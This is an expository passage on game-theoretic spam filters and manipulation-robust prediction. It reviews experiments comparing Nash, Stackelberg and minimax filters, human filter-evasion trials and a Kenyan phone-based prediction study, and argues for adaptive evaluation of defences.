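A provider that runs the aggressive filter on 40% of messages gains 1.4 if spammers respond with plain mail and loses 0.6 if they don't, so it needs to be only 30% sure that they will. The insurer has much less to gain and much more to lose, so it would have to be about 98% sure that it faces the self-interested customer and not the antagonist before choosing a weight of 1.5 over the minimax weight of 1. Even a small increase above 1 is worthwhile only if the insurer is more than 90% sure.

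The provider needs to know what share $s$ of spammers send plain mail, but not why. Its payoff is $1.4+2s$, which beats the minimax guarantee of 2 whenever $s$ is above 30%. A spammer who doesn't send plain mail lowers $s$ by the same amount whether it wants to harm the provider, never heard about the policy or made a mistake. The trial suggested earlier, with a published policy on some of the provider's domains, would measure $s$ directly. If 40 out of 100 independent spammers sent plain mail, the estimate would be about two standard errors above 30%.

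The provider needs to know more about spammers' reasons if it wants to predict their response to a policy it hasn't tried. It could fit a model of their payoffs and mistakes to the first trial, write down a forecast for a second policy, and test it on other domains. It should also keep measuring after it adopts a policy, because new spammers may have different goals and existing ones may adapt. If the share of spammers sending plain mail drops below 30%, the provider should go back to running the aggressive filter on every message.

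## What experiments show about the choice of model

Most researchers have tested their models on old mail, because a trial of published filters would need a provider willing to risk its customers' mail. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer used four email archives to compare filters built on zero-sum, Nash and Stackelberg games.

### Three kinds of game, four archives

The largest archive held 169,612 messages that an email service provider collected between 2007 and 2010. The others were mailing-list messages mixed with spam from a spam trap (1999 to 2006), a private collection that included the researchers' own mail and newsletters (2005 to 2010), and TREC 2007, a public collection covering about three months.

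Brückner and Scheffer drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in each archive, trained every filter on them, and repeated this 20 times. They split the later mail chronologically into 20 blocks and calculated each filter's F-measure on every block. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the share of blocked mail that is spam and the share of spam that the filter blocks. A filter beat another on a block if its F-measure was significantly higher in a paired t-test at the 5% level. Each pair of filters was therefore compared on 80 blocks across the archives.

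| Comparison | Wins | Losses | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg (logistic) against Nash | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Stackelberg (logistic) against worst-case Stackelberg | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Stackelberg (logistic) against zero-sum SVM | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| Nash against worst-case Stackelberg | 57 | 2 | 21 |
| Nash against zero-sum SVM | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Stackelberg (linear) against zero-sum SVM | 23 | 20 | 37 |
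| Zero-sum SVM against worst-case Stackelberg | 39 | 10 | 31 |

The zero-sum SVM is the SVM for invariances, here with an adversary that can rescale features.

The assumed payoffs seem to have mattered more than the order of moves. The logistic Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter both assume a sender who wants mail delivered, and they differ mainly in who moves first. The logistic Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter only narrowly. The worst-case Stackelberg filter has the same order of moves as the logistic one but assumes a pure antagonist, and it lost heavily to both. Against all six opponents, the Nash filter had a better record than the logistic Stackelberg filter, winning 288 comparisons and losing 41, while the logistic Stackelberg filter won 243 and lost 62.

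The last two rows of the table weaken the case that payoffs explain the differences between filters. The two zero-sum filters performed very differently, and the better one nearly tied with the linear Stackelberg filter. So the changes a model allows the adversary to make can matter about as much as the adversary's goal.

The win counts also look more precise than they are. The t-tests account for the random draw of 400 training messages, but the 20 blocks from one archive are not 20 independent groups of spammers, so a filter that happens to suit that archive can win up to 20 times.

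On TREC 2007, most of the filters did about equally well, probably because the mail changed little in three months. On the provider's archive, most of the game-based filters clearly outperformed ordinary ones when training data were scarce, but the gap narrowed as the training set grew from 50 messages to 3,200. A filter can learn little about spammers' future tricks from more old mail, so some of the advantage may have come from making better use of a small sample.

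### The same archives a year later

Brückner and colleagues tested filters on the same four archives again in 2012, but left out the Stackelberg filters. Nash logistic regression beat a zero-sum SVM 57:5. This zero-sum SVM, whose adversary deletes words from spam, differed from the 2011 version. It lost 20:30 to an ordinary SVM, which the 2011 version had beaten 64:2.

Even the two ordinary filters ranked differently in the two papers, with logistic regression beating the SVM 44:6 in the 2011 paper and losing to it 2:40 in the 2012 paper. Details such as how the researchers tuned each filter evidently had a large effect, so a result like 30:18 is hard to interpret. The Nash filter's lead over ordinary filters is better supported, since it beat both of them easily in both papers.

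In their 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues also tested whether the learner can estimate how easily senders change their mail, which the model represents as the adversary's penalty $\rho_A$. They trained filters on the 2,000 oldest messages, tuned the penalties on the next 2,000, and tested the results on the rest. The choice of $\rho_A$ made almost no difference on the tuning messages, although the penalties had a much stronger effect on later mail. A provider could therefore tune its own penalty on recent mail but would have to learn about the adversary's in some other way.

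The uniqueness condition from their theorem, $\rho_L\rho_A\ge1$, was stricter than necessary in the experiments. Every run reached the same equilibrium from random starting points even when the product was as low as one quarter. At much lower values, some runs did not converge or moved towards different equilibria.

At equilibrium, the model predicted heavy editing of spam and almost none of legitimate mail, as the 2011 Stackelberg model had. On the provider's archive, senders added or deleted 53.7 words per spam message and 1.7 per legitimate one. On the other archives, the averages ranged from 19.5 to 35.5 words for spam and were below one for legitimate mail. The zero-sum adversary could delete up to 25 words from each spam message, and it deleted nearly that many on every archive.

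Brückner and colleagues then simulated an adversary that plays its part of the Nash equilibrium. The table gives the F-measure of ordinary logistic regression and of the Nash filter, with and without the adversary's changes. The last column shows how likely the simulated changes would have to be for the Nash filter to be the better choice. It applies the earlier formula $H/(G+H)$, with the F-measure as the provider's payoff and ordinary logistic regression as the alternative.

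| Archive | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Nash, unchanged mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, altered mail | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 | 72% |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 14% |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 | 14% |

The Nash filter did better on altered mail in every archive, as expected when the adversary behaves exactly as the filter assumes. But on two archives it lost more on unchanged mail than it gained on altered mail. The simulated adversary also made the same changes whichever filter it faced, so it never exploited the ordinary filter's particular weaknesses.

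### Spammers who never saw the filters

The main weakness of both studies is that the spammers in the archives were responding to whatever filters providers used at the time, not to the filters under test. The mail also changed for other reasons, such as new products to advertise and new topics on the mailing lists. The tests therefore measure how well a filter tolerates drift when a provider trains it once on 400 messages and then leaves it unchanged, in one case for up to seven years.

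The near-tie between the Nash and Stackelberg filters is weak evidence about the order of moves, because the researchers tested both on archived mail. That mail stays the same whichever filter they run, so no spammer reacts to the leader's choice. If the spammers in the filter game had disguised all the mail in an archive, a researcher using it would reject the tolerant filter, because the archive would contain none of the plain mail that spammers would send in response to that filter.

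The comparison of payoffs is more informative, because real spammers wanted their mail delivered and the archives contain the changes they made to get it through. But an archive can show only which filter performed best against those changes, and spammers might have responded to a different filter with different changes.

### People paid to get past a filter

Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, studied people who did respond to the filter they faced. They recruited 265 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each task, participants received a spam or phishing email and had 20 attempts to edit it so that it passed a filter. After each attempt, they learned whether the email had passed. If it had, they received a score, which was higher the closer the email was to the original. Their best score determined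 their pay for the task, between $1 and $5.

The filter used naive Bayes with 500 words and never changed, so the learner had committed and the participants were followers. They could learn about the filter only by testing it. In some tasks, the filter reversed each decision with a probability of 10%.

Participants scored an average of 26.9 without these reversals and 20.3 with them. The filter blocked 77% of messages without the reversals and 82% with them. These percentages understate the difference in skill, because random reversals would have lowered the share blocked from 77% to about 72% if participants had written equally good messages in both cases. The 82% rate implies that the filter would have blocked about 90% of the messages written under noise if none of its decisions had been reversed.

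Noise apparently made the filter harder to learn. Most reversals let through a message that the filter would normally have blocked, so participants were likely to build on a version that didn't work. After a reversal, the odds that the filter would block the next message were more than 20 times higher.

Ke and colleagues recommend adding a small amount of noise to filters, though they acknowledge that this makes the filters less accurate. Noise of 10% would be far too much for a mail provider, because the filter would block one in ten legitimate messages.

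The benefit also depended on participants not knowing about the noise. Only 15 of the 20 attempts counted towards the final score. Someone who knew the reversal rate could have submitted the original spam unchanged 15 times, with a 79% chance of getting it through at least once and earning the maximum score. The experiment therefore supports secret noise much more than it supports a mixed commitment, in which the randomisation is announced.

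The participants also fell far short of the perfect followers that most models assume. Even without noise, most of their messages failed, and after several failures in a row they spent less time on the next attempt. They preferred small changes to spelling. Character substitutions made up over 45% of edits, and synonyms less than 3%. A misspelled word can get past the filter and still be readable, so a model that treats it as deleted probably overstates how much the spammer loses by evading the filter.

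Ke and colleagues found that messages were harder to disguise when the filter used a larger share of their words. They conclude that removing features from a filter can make evasion easier, which seems to conflict with the design of the minimax classifiers that drop weak features. However, they compared ten emails under one filter. A direct test would compare filters with different numbers of features on the same emails.

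Paid volunteers may behave differently from professional spammers, who have more experience and more at stake. The experiment also did not compare filters built on different games.

### A published rule in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a Stackelberg model on people who could see it and respond. Participants in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. For example, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were high earners, which gave them a reason to change how they called and texted.

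The researchers first measured how easily people change each behaviour by offering random payments for actions such as sending texts or answering calls. Sending a text was much easier to manipulate than making a call. They then built two linear rules for each characteristic. The standard rule used LASSO, a common method that selects a few useful predictors and ignores manipulation. The Stackelberg rule accounted for how people would respond to its weights, assuming they maximise their payment minus the cost of changing their behaviour. This model of people's responses is the linear-loss adversary of Brückner and Scheffer, but with costs estimated from real people.

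Some participants saw the exact formula, and others learned only which characteristic the app was trying to guess. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) in the payment, averaged over all characteristics.

| Situation | Standard rule | Stackelberg rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate (predicted) | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula public, predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |
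| Formula public, observed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was public, the Stackelberg rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. If nobody manipulated their behaviour, its error would be about 2% higher than the standard rule's. The two rules did about equally well when the formula was secret. People who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Only 38.5% of the estimated effects were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when the formula was public. This fits the theory that a commitment works only if the other player knows about it.

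The observed gap between the two rules was $0.51, much smaller than the $3.76 the researchers' model had predicted. Nearly all of the shortfall arose because people manipulated the standard rule far less than predicted. A learner can benefit from moving first without a perfect model of its adversary, but forecasts of how large the benefit will be may be far off. In simulations in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the Stackelberg rule sometimes beat the alternatives even when it was based on the wrong manipulation costs.

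The main results do not include a minimax rule. A minimax rule that allowed for people faking any pattern of phone use would ignore the phone data and pay everyone the same. That might have worked well here, because phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. If the other characteristics were equally hard to predict, a constant payment would have had an error of about $3.72, lower than that of either public rule. The experiment is good evidence for anticipating manipulation when a learner has to use the data, but it doesn't show that using the data was worthwhile.

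Experiments that measure manipulation costs are expensive. In an online appendix from August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues looked at a cheaper option, asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond. For income, with a public formula, the predicted error was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a Stackelberg rule based on the survey, and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. The survey captured about four fifths of the benefit predicted for the experiment-based rule. For intelligence, it captured none, though there was little to gain. These figures are the model's predictions, and the model greatly overstated the benefit of the Stackelberg rule in the field.

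### Letting the attacker respond to the finished defence

A test also has an order of play. If researchers prepare the attacks before they build the defence, the attacker moves first and cannot respond to the defence. Dalvi and colleagues' adjusted filter did well in such a test, despite its weakness against undisguised spam. A model that will stay in place after deployment needs an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker studies the finished defence and designs a new attack for it.

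The attacker should be free to change its method as well as its inputs. Standard attacks on image classifiers compute new images for every network, but a defence can still happen to block the search method they use. In 2025, researchers found that published defences for language models did much worse against attacks adapted to them than in their original tests.

Adaptive evaluation usually assumes zero-sum payoffs, since the researchers playing the attacker try to cause as many failures as possible. This suits a minimax defence, but it can make a good Stackelberg defence look poor. In the earlier insurance example, an evaluator who tested only against an antagonist would tell the insurer to use the minimax weight, even if every real customer just wanted a lower premium.

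The experiment by Ke and colleagues could be extended to test the effects of payoffs and the order of moves together. Researchers could train minimax, Nash and Stackelberg filters on the same mail and randomly assign participants to them. They could pay some participants for each readable advertisement that gets through and others for every error they cause, including blocked legitimate mail. Half of each group could see the filter's word scores before they start. If the Nash and Stackelberg filters still tied against participants who had seen the scores and were paid for delivered advertisements, the near-tie on the archives would be much better evidence that the order of moves matters little for spam.
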